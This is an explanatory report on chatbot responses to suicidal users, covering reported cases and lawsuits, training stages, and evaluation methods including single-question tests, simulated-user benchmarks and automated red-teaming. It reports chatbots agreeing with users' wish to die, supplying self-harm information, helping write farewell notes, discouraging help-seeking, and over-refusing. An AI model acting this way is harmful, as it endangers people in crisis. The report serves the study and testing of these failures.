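# Testing versus training as ways to stop chatbots encouraging suicide and self-harm

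## What goes wrong in these conversations, and where can developers intervene?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, systems that have learned to produce text from an enormous number of written examples. Their makers do not market them as a health service, but many people bring them problems they would otherwise take to a friend or a doctor. Some of these people have suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Chatbots have sometimes answered them in ways that made things worse, and the families of several people who died have sued.

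Developers can test a model before release and hold back or repair one that fails, or they can change how it behaves through its training and the safeguards around it. Either way, they first have to decide what counts as a bad response, and there are several kinds.

### The kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is when a chatbot endorses a person's wish to die or injure themselves, or presents death as a reasonable answer to their troubles. The chatbot doesn't have to raise the subject itself, because language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. This does little damage in a conversation about a film, but it can do a great deal when a user says that nothing will ever improve and the model agrees.

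A chatbot gives practical help when it supplies information that a person could use to harm themselves. It can do this without an encouraging tone, perhaps as neutrally as it would answer a chemistry student. In the lawsuits that a California court has grouped together, plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT both endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

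A chatbot can also help with a related task, such as polishing a farewell note. The request is alarming because of its purpose, but the note reads like any other letter and contains no dangerous information, so a filter that looks only for instructions will let it through.

Users often don't state the purpose of a request, and the chatbot misses it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but mean something else when read with earlier signs of distress, which may be many messages back or in a separate conversation. Explicit statements are easier to catch. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) opened conversations with explicit statements at three levels of severity, adapted from a clinical scale: passive ideation (wishing not to be alive), active ideation (thinking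 of killing oneself) and intent. In every conversation, the chatbot made a referral to help within five such messages.

Some chatbots discourage users from seeking help. A chatbot can do this by advising someone to keep their thoughts secret, but it may have the same effect merely by being easier to talk to than other people. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. They had turned to AI most often because they feared the consequences of telling another person, and less often because they could not get care. Those who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more chatbot behaviour that made harm easier, and more reliance on the chatbot. The survey relied on participants' memories and cannot show that the chatbot caused these differences.

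The last failure is withdrawal, where someone asks for support and the chatbot declines to discuss the subject or repeats a helpline number whatever the person says. This is one form of over-refusal, which also includes declining harmless requests, such as those from a student writing about suicide prevention.

### Why avoiding one failure can cause another

A model that refuses everything to do with suicide will never give practical help with it, but it will also turn away the person who wants to talk, the nurse and the bereaved parent. OpenAI tries to reduce this trade-off by training its models to refuse only the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest with care. This works when the unsafe part can be clearly separated from the rest. Anthropic sorts its test messages into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous groups. It puts fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress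 in the ambiguous group because people in very different states can use the same words.

Warmth involves a similar trade-off. A model that acknowledges a person's feelings is less likely to drive them away, but acknowledgement can turn into agreement. Anthropic encountered this problem in its models of late 2025. It had each model continue older conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been sycophantic, and counted how often the new model corrected course. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back, did so 37% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time, and Anthropic thinks the likely reason is that it had reduced that model's pushback because users could find it excessive. The conversations were not specifically about suicide, so the percentages are weak evidence about that subject, but changing a model's friendliness also affects how it responds in conversations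 about suicide.

Making a model more alert to faint signs of danger can also lead it to treat ordinary unhappiness as an emergency. Experts don't agree on exactly where the balance lies. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so any score for "good" responses reflects some of that disagreement.

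### How many people are involved

The most widely cited figure comes from the same OpenAI publication of October 2025, in which OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025), so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. This figure covers a wider category and counts messages instead of people.

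No newer estimate of the share seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the number of users has grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. If the share were still 0.15%, that would be 1.35 million people, the figure the American broadcaster NPR used in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

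These totals are less certain than they look. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, because these conversations are so rare that a small difference in method can change the result a lot. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in every 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 people in the weekly count, a third of the total. The 0.15% figure could also be too low, because it leaves out people who only hint at suicide.

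The figure also doesn't show how ChatGPT answered. If it answered 99% of these people well, the other 1% would still be 12,000 people every week, so a test score that sounds excellent may not be enough to show that a model is safe.

### Three cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. He died by suicide, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that she alleged his long and intimate exchanges with the chatbots led to his death.

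No court decided whether that was true. Moen (2026) summarizes the court dockets in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, published on an app maker's website. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go forward, which meant only that they deserved a hearing. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, but the docket does not show the terms. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October, and Garcia permanently dismissed the suit on 15 October. As of 25 October 2026, Moen writes, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

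Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) call the case the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of Adam's safety (Fortune, 2025).

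OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also argues that his misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company adds that the family's complaint quoted his chats selectively.

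Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still fail badly in the messages between. The remedy that the parents' complaint implies also carries risk, since cutting off the conversation is a way of withdrawing from a boy in danger.

Their suit is still open. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT cases that a single San Francisco judge now handles together. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen such cases in July 2026 and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The families were still pressing their claims on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). The state of Florida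 also sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. Her parents chose not to sue. Months after her death, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry on Rottenberg's laptop, which her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared with NPR. Rottenberg had told the chatbot things she had not told her parents, her closest friend or her human therapist. ChatGPT did recommend 988, the American crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, though the log cannot establish whom she would have told without it.

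In both ChatGPT cases, the chatbot apparently pointed the person to help, so a test that checked only for a helpline number would have passed it.

### From training to use

A model goes through several stages before its words reach a user, and each gives the developer a different kind of opportunity.

| Stage | What happens | Measures or changes behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | The model learns to continue text | Changes |
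| Post-training | The developer shapes how the model acts as an assistant | Changes |
| Pre-release testing | Testers score the model's responses | Measures |
| System prompt | The developer gives the model standing instructions | Changes |
| Classifiers | Separate models scan conversations for risk | Measure, and change what the user sees if an action follows |
| Monitoring in use | The developer studies real conversations and may alert someone | Measures, unless an action follows |

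In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. That text includes clinical advice about suicide, but also fiction and despairing forum posts, and learning to predict it does not by itself steer the model towards the advice. The model also learns to match the tone and content of the preceding text, which is the wrong response when a conversation has turned hopeless.

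Post-training is the further training that turns this predictor into an assistant. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company decides what counts as appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from its own view of the character Claude should have. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy, as it explains in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Its October 2025 update to GPT-5 largely continued this work. OpenAI acknowledges in the same publication that parts of this training can wear off in very long conversations, so a model that first names a hotline may give an answer it should not many messages later.

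Testing before release finds such faults but does not fix them. An evaluation is a planned test of how a model responds, scored against written criteria called a rubric. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to bring out harmful responses. A single-turn test scores one reply to one message, so it cannot detect the weakening of safeguards over long conversations that OpenAI describes. A multi-turn test covers several exchanges. Since few testers can write thousands of conversations by hand, they often use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a given history and level of risk, and a model judge, another language model that scores the result. They may then report an appropriate response rate, the share of test conversations in which the model met the rubric throughout. In prefilling, a harder test, testers give the model an existing conversation as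 if it were its own and ask it to continue.

The system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that the model reads before the user's first message. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon to change the model's behaviour without retraining, but the change applies only to the product that uses that prompt. Anthropic puts guidance on sensitive conversations into the system prompt for Claude.ai, but runs its suicide and self-harm tests without it to see the model's underlying tendencies. The behaviour scored in those tests therefore differs slightly from what Claude.ai users encounter.

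A classifier is a separate model that scans a conversation and flags signs of risk. How well a flag protects users depends on the action the developer attaches to it. On Claude.ai, a flag triggers a banner with links to helplines. OpenAI uses classifiers to block responses that go against its models' safety training, and has acknowledged that some got through because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

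Making a classifier more sensitive produces false alarms, and a very large number of them when the signs it detects are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show explicit signs in a week, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 798.8 million. It would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so only about one flag in eight would be right. An unneeded banner does a user little harm, but an unneeded message to a relative could do a good deal, so it makes sense that OpenAI involves people in that step. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets an adult name someone for the company to notify, with both trained reviewers and automated systems helping to detect the danger.

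Monitoring chatbots in use also shows developers what their tests left out. It produced the 0.15% estimate and the material for Anthropic's prefilled tests on suicide and self-harm, which start from real conversations that users of older Claude models had shared through a feedback button. OpenAI describes its work as a cycle in which it defines a harm, measures it, checks the definitions with outside experts, changes the model or the product, and measures again.

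## How are chatbots tested for harmful responses about suicide?

The simplest test is to send a chatbot one question and score the reply. The best-known example is *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, published in August 2025 by Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Its scores are out of date because the chatbots have changed, but researchers still use its questions.

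### One question, one reply

McBain's team wrote 30 questions about suicide, covering statistics, policy, the process of a suicide attempt, and requests for advice or support. Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly, and the team used the average ratings to sort the questions into five levels, from very low to very high risk. The team then asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). Repetition matters because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

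Two researchers read all 9,000 replies. They marked a reply as direct if it gave specific information on the question, and as nondirect if it refused, deflected or stayed general.

The team tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The chatbots mostly matched the clinicians' judgement at the two ends of the risk scale. None directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude directly answered every very-low-risk one. But ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, although the clinicians wanted more caution with the high-risk questions. Claude directly answered 69% of the high-risk questions. Gemini directly answered only 20% of them, but it also answered only a quarter of the very-low-risk questions, which suggests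 that it was avoiding the whole subject.

HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer did not differ statistically between the very-low-risk questions and those at the low, medium or high level. The very-low-risk level contained only four questions, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Whether a chatbot answers directly is a useful measure only when considered with the risk level and the type of question. When someone asks where to find support, for example, a clinician would want the chatbot to answer directly, but ChatGPT often declined to. When it did refer people to a crisis line, it gave an outdated number.

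*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the research, also concludes from four studies that chatbots fail to match clinicians at intermediate levels of risk. Its conclusion that they match clinicians adequately at the extremes looks too generous, since two of the four studies found that chatbots underrated the most severe cases. Those two studies asked chatbots to estimate a person's risk, which is a different task from deciding whether to answer a question.

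Several of the RAND researchers repeated their test in March 2026 and reported the results in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They put the same 30 questions to newer versions of the three chatbots and to two others, Grok and Llama. They collected 30,000 replies, half through the public apps and half through the programming interfaces that other companies use to build on the models. This time an AI model coded the replies, and its coding matched that of human readers on 96% of a sample of 300.

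The models directly answered 25% of the very-high-risk questions through the programming interfaces, compared with under 5% in the apps. The 2024 models, which the team also tested without the apps, had answered none. A few questions account for the whole increase. Through the programming interface, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never directly answered three of the six very-high-risk questions, but it answered each of the other three in at least 90 of 100 attempts.

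Single-turn tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them when a new model appears. *Beyond Simulations* used the RAND questions to collect another 12,000 replies. But the questions are tidier than what a distressed person would type, and a chatbot may refuse because it has matched a keyword rather than understood the situation. Single replies also can't show whether a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI has acknowledged they can.

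### A whole conversation with a simulated user

VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, is a multi-turn test from Spring Health, an American mental health company. The company released a first version for public comment in October 2025, and anyone can download the code. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which a simulated user talks to the chatbot, a model judge scores the conversation, and the software adds up the scores.

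The simulated users are based on 100 written personas. Clinicians first decided that 30 would be at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The 10 at no risk show whether a chatbot raises false alarms. The developers then randomly assigned the other characteristics, including age, gender, money worries, isolation, access to care, recent triggers and how openly the person talks. Two language models suggested biographical details and opening phrases, and clinicians checked the finished list.

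Randomly assigning characteristics to the personas gives the test variety and stops its designers from writing the same familiar patient repeatedly. But it also treats those characteristics as unrelated, when isolation, money trouble and poor access to care often occur together. Because 90% of the personas carry some risk, the results cannot show how often ordinary users receive a bad response.

Each persona goes into a system prompt that tells a language model to play that person and write as they would. Unlike real users, early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers added instructions on style and told the simulated users to leave if they felt they would get nothing more useful from the conversation. Many now leave in apparent frustration. Belli and colleagues recommend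 two conversations per persona, each with at most 30 turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply.

The judge then rates each conversation on five dimensions, from "best practice" down to "high potential for harm". A middle rating is for chatbots that fall short but are unlikely to hurt anyone. If the user gave no sign of risk, the judge marks the dimension as not relevant.

| Dimension | What the chatbot should do | Example of high potential for harm |
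|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Notice statements that may indicate suicide risk | Ignoring such a statement |
| Confirms risk | Ask clearly about safety or suicidal thoughts | Never asking when there are signs of risk |
| Guides to human care | Offer suitable crisis resources and encourage contact with people | Discouraging or trying to replace human support |
| Supportive conversation | Acknowledge the person's experience without reinforcing suicidal thinking | Blaming the person, or agreeing too readily |
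| Follows AI boundaries | Be clear about its limits and avoid fuelling harm | Giving harmful information or presenting suicide as glamorous |

In an earlier version, the judge received the whole rubric at once and returned its ratings, and nobody could tell how it had arrived at them. It now works through a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of which it answers with yes or no. Within each dimension, questions about the most serious failings come first. If the judge finds a failing, that failing sets the rating and the judge moves on to the next dimension. A chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge goes through every question and finds nothing wrong.

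The results are useful to a developer because they show which failing lowered the rating. They are also incomplete, because the judge stops at the first failing and may miss others. One answer can move a conversation from the best rating to the worst.

The software calculates what share of conversations received each rating on each dimension. It leaves conversations without relevant risk out of the main percentages. If 20 of 200 conversations have no relevant risk and 90 of the other 180 earn "best practice", the score is 50%, not 45%. Including those 20 would make a chatbot's score depend partly on how many simulated users happened to reveal any risk.

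The result is a grid of 20 numbers with no overall score. A single average could hide the failure of a chatbot that reliably gives out a helpline number but never asks whether the person is safe. But without an overall score, two models are hard to rank, and a developer deciding whether to release one still has to choose which failures to tolerate and how many.

VERA-MH scores only the model's text, so a helpline banner in the app does not count towards the score. All the personas speak English, and they mostly reflect life in the United States. Each test conversation starts with no history and ends within 30 turns, whereas Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months.

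### Do clinicians agree with the judge?

An automated test is unreliable if its judge rates responses poorly. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), Belli, Bentley and colleagues reported that VERA-MH's first judge gave the same rating as a clinician only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the dimension being rated, and tended to be more lenient.

A larger study by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, followed in 2026, after the developers had revised the rubric. The team generated 90 conversations from the ten original personas, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 each played the chatbot in 30. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot produced it. Four language models then judged the same conversations using the same form.

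The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Pairs of clinicians disagreed 17% of the time, compared with about 72% expected by chance, and their alpha was 0.77. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

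With GPT-4o as judge, alpha between the judge and the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81. The other three judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with than a single clinician, so these scores don't show that the judge is better than a clinician. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

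For safety, a judge's mistakes matter more than its average performance. The clinicians' majority rating was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases. The best judge on this measure, GPT-5.2, identified 90 of them, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified 82, so the judges missed between 15% and 23%. Running the same judge again would not help much, because each judge gave nearly identical ratings in five repeated runs and would tend to miss the same cases.

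The clinicians also disagreed starkly with each other. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The rubric's design probably explains part of this, because two people who differ on one serious item will give opposite ratings even if they agree on everything else.

The most frequent serious failing in the conversations was that the chatbot did not establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Clinicians recorded this in 53% of their ratings for "confirms risk". They recorded harmful information in about 4% of their ratings for "follows AI boundaries", so a test for dangerous content alone would have missed most of the problems they found.

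On a scale from 1 to 5, the clinicians gave the simulated users a median of 4 for how realistic they seemed as people with mental health problems, but 3 for how realistically they communicated. Several clinicians noticed that the simulated users repeated themselves. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to help.

How openly the simulated users talked was a more serious problem. Clinicians' ratings of openness matched the persona's instructions only 37% of the time, little better than guessing among the three levels. Their ratings of suicide risk matched 72% of the time, but when the ratings didn't match, the clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the persona was supposed to have.

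This matters because chatbots are most likely to miss people who are reserved. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes the same weakness in patient simulators more widely: simulated patients usually disclose what a clinician asks for, while real patients often withhold information and play down their symptoms. If the reserved personas in VERA-MH don't come across as reserved, a good score is weak evidence of how a chatbot treats reserved people.

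It isn't obvious what the simulated users should resemble, though. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot. A clinician could therefore mark down a simulated user for behaving as a real user would. Comparing simulated users with real conversations would be a better test of their realism than collecting more clinician ratings.

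The agreement figures also come from only six clinicians, all of whom worked for Spring Health, which makes the test, and had trained together on the rubric. Clinicians elsewhere might agree less with one another and with the judge. The study covers the version with ten personas, so its figures may not hold for the current version, which has 100.

### Looking for failures on purpose

The simulated users in VERA-MH play their roles without steering the conversation toward a failure, whereas red-teamers try to make the chatbot fail. A human red-teamer can notice a hesitant reply, follow it up, and change approach when one isn't working. This can uncover failures that nobody thought to cover in a fixed list of questions. Red-teaming also makes it harder for a developer to do well by tuning a model to the test, deliberately or not, which is a constant risk with published questions.

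But human red-teaming is slow, and two testers will rarely run the same test. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* that testers may also rely on a few favourite tactics that real users never use. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) adds that experts who pretend to be patients are not really affected by what the chatbot tells them, so they cannot show whether it would make a patient worse. Its alternative is a simulated patient whose thoughts and emotions change over several sessions. This lets researchers study slow deterioration, which a short test misses, but the deterioration is simulated by a computer model, and a real person might react differently.

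Automated red-teaming uses a language model as the attacker. Weilnhammer and colleagues built one such system, SIM-VAIL. They created 30 user profiles by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a harmful belief or help with a risky action. The attacking model had to stay true to its profile while planning messages likely to draw out a harmful response. Each conversation ended when this model rated its attack a success, or after ten turns. The researchers ran each profile three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

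An AI model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for several kinds of risk. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, but this finding is harder to interpret because a conversation stopped once an attack succeeded. Those conversations ended on a bad reply, so their scores are likely to rise towards the end. The conversations that lasted all ten turns were mostly those in which the chatbot resisted the attack, and they lower the scores for later turns.

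The researchers also tested the chatbots with simulated users who wanted the same six things but had no mental health vulnerability. The chatbots behaved significantly better with these users, so the faults that the attacks found depended at least partly on the users' vulnerability, not just on their insistence.

Twenty-seven clinicians checked samples of the conversations and rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or better. Their ratings of concerning behaviour correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The clinicians' ratings correlated with one another's at only 0.41. They were rating how concerning a single exchange was, without the checklist and joint training that the VERA-MH raters had. The 0.49 can't be compared directly with VERA-MH's 0.81, which is a different statistic. Judges and clinicians agree better when the question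 is narrow, such as whether the chatbot gave a crisis number. But some important failures, such as gradually encouraging someone to depend on the chatbot, are hard to break down into narrow questions.

The choice of attacker and judge can also change a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour, almost the best possible score, when a second copy of the model acted as the attacker and Claude models acted as judges. When GPT-5 filled both roles, the average rose to 1.9, which was still lower than any other chatbot's score in the original test.

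A single red-teaming transcript can prove that a failure exists, but red-teaming cannot show how common the failure is, because the attacker steers the conversation towards it. If an attacker succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the share of vulnerable users who would receive a harmful reply could be far lower, or it could be higher among users whom the attacker did not imitate. To estimate a rate, testers need a large sample of conversations that nobody has steered.

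### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a model responds appropriately in 58% of 48 test conversations. Another 48 conversations of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different score, just as a second opinion poll would. If p is the share of successes and n the number of independent conversations, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here p(1 − p) is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. Dividing by 48 and taking the square root gives 0.071, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.14. The margin is 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%.

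Comparing two models is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. With 48 conversations per model and scores near 58%, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 20 percentage points, so a newer model that scored 70% might be no better than an older one that scored 58%. Halving that margin takes four times as many conversations.

The formula fails when a model passes every conversation, because it gives a margin of zero even after only ten conversations. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate still compatible with no observed failures at the 95% level. For small f, this rate is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

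The table shows both calculations for tests of different sizes. The last column gives the result if each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate had one conversation.

| Independent conversations | Margin on a score of 58% | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | The same rate among 1.2 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 points | 6.3% | 75,000 |
| 200 | 7 points | 1.5% | 18,000 |
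| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.3% | 3,600 |
| 30,000 | 0.6 points | 0.01% | 120 |

A chatbot could get a perfect score on 200 conversations, the number that VERA-MH's developers recommend, and still have 18,000 bad conversations a week. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test conversations without a failure.

Money is not the main obstacle to testing. Belli and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one chatbot at about $220. At the same rate, about $1.10 per conversation, 30,000 conversations would cost about $33,000, which is very little for a company that trains leading models.

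Making the conversations independent is much harder. Cantor's team put six very-high-risk questions to Claude 100 times each. Claude almost always answered three of them and never answered the other three, so the 600 replies are not 600 independent pieces of evidence about how it handles such questions. More repeats would have measured its behaviour on those six questions more precisely, but would not have shown how it would respond to a seventh.

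Conversations that share a persona also give less information than the same number of independent ones. The usual correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per persona and r is the correlation between their results. In SIM-VAIL, repeated runs with the same profile and chatbot had a correlation of 0.75. If VERA-MH's pairs of conversations were that similar, its 200 conversations would give only about as much information as 114 independent ones. The SIM-VAIL figure partly reflects differences between chatbots, so the correlation for a single chatbot is probably lower. But a developer who reached 30,000 conversations by running 100 personas 300 times each would still have tested only 100 kinds of user.

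The judge also makes errors. If it catches 80% of harmful conversations, roughly the VERA-MH judges' rate on harmful ratings, a test that finds no failures needs 37,500 conversations instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. This assumes the judge misses failures at random. If it always misses one kind of failure, running more conversations won't reveal it.

False alarms are also a problem. If a chatbot failed in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 30,000 conversations would contain about three real failures. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless conversations would add about 300 false alarms, and people would have to read all the flagged conversations to find the three real failures.

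## What do tests of recent models find?

In 2026 several research groups tested how recent models respond to people at risk of suicide. They mostly agree that these models now seldom encourage suicide, but disagree about how well the models respond in other ways. The leading models score above 95 out of 100 on one test. In about a third of conversations on another test, models that recognised a crisis still left out something a clinician wanted.

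### Encouragement has become rare

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published one of the broadest of these tests on 31 August 2026. Its researchers created 157 simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy), and deliberately made many of them difficult cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, with 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are exploratory and clinicians are less sure how harmful they are.

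According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce therefore relied on two of the companies it was evaluating for information about real use. Outsiders can check much of the rest of the study because Transluce has published its transcripts, its rubrics and a template of its agreements with the companies.

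Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and connected users with human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Transluce could test the older models only through the programming interface, because their developers had already withdrawn them from the public apps. The apps may have had safeguards that the test missed, so the comparison is better evidence of how far the models have improved than of how the products people used in 2024 and 2025 behaved.

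Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend using SIM-VAIL, the automated red-teaming system whose attacking model plays vulnerable users. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, they report that newer chatbots behaved better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Grok 4 had the highest average score for concerning behaviour.

Grok is also the clearest exception to the general improvement. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London released a test of five models with simulated users who had symptoms of psychosis. Grok endorsed one simulated user's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. One conversation can't show how often Grok does this, but a low average rate of harmful replies across many developers' models doesn't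 protect someone who uses the worst of them.

In an earlier study, *Between Help and Harm* (2025), Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Llama 4 Scout. They took more than 2,000 user messages from 12 public sources and rated the replies on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. They concluded that chatbots urgently needed to detect crises better and pay more attention to context. Their results are only a rough baseline because two of the three models were small, cheap versions of OpenAI's models.

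### Farewell notes and fiction

Many of the remaining problems in Transluce's results arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models will still help with creative writing about suicide when the details suggest that the user may be writing about themselves. They also sometimes help with farewell notes. Axios reports that most models are too willing to do both, but Transluce describes a continuing willingness to write the fiction and a few remaining instances of help with preparing for death, including notes.

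The model often gives this help in the same reply as good advice. It may urge the user to seek support and then supply the note or story anyway. This is some improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the text without expressing any concern. Such replies are hard to score, because they would pass a check for referrals to help but fail one for harmful assistance.

Fiction is the harder of the two to judge. Novelists and songwriters have long written about suicide, and a chatbot that refused to help with any such work would turn down many legitimate requests. Transluce calls this a grey area, and the rate at which models help with such fiction does not measure how often they cause harm. But Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend showed her fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide, including a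 prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

### Asking about the danger

A chatbot can avoid all of these failures and still not find out whether the person is safe. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether chatbots find this out. It uses 200 vignettes, or short case descriptions, of which 160 involve an active risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several together. GPT-4o plays the person in each vignette for up to 20 turns, and the risk may emerge gradually. The researchers keep the vignettes and scoring examples private so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

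The researchers ran the full set on 125 configurations of 33 base models from 14 providers. A configuration is a model together with its system prompt and reasoning setting, which controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

GPT-4o also acts as the judge. To check it, six clinicians rated 151 conversations, and the researchers combined their ratings into a consensus. The judge matched the consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. As with VERA-MH, the judge's figure is higher partly because a consensus is easier to match than a single clinician.

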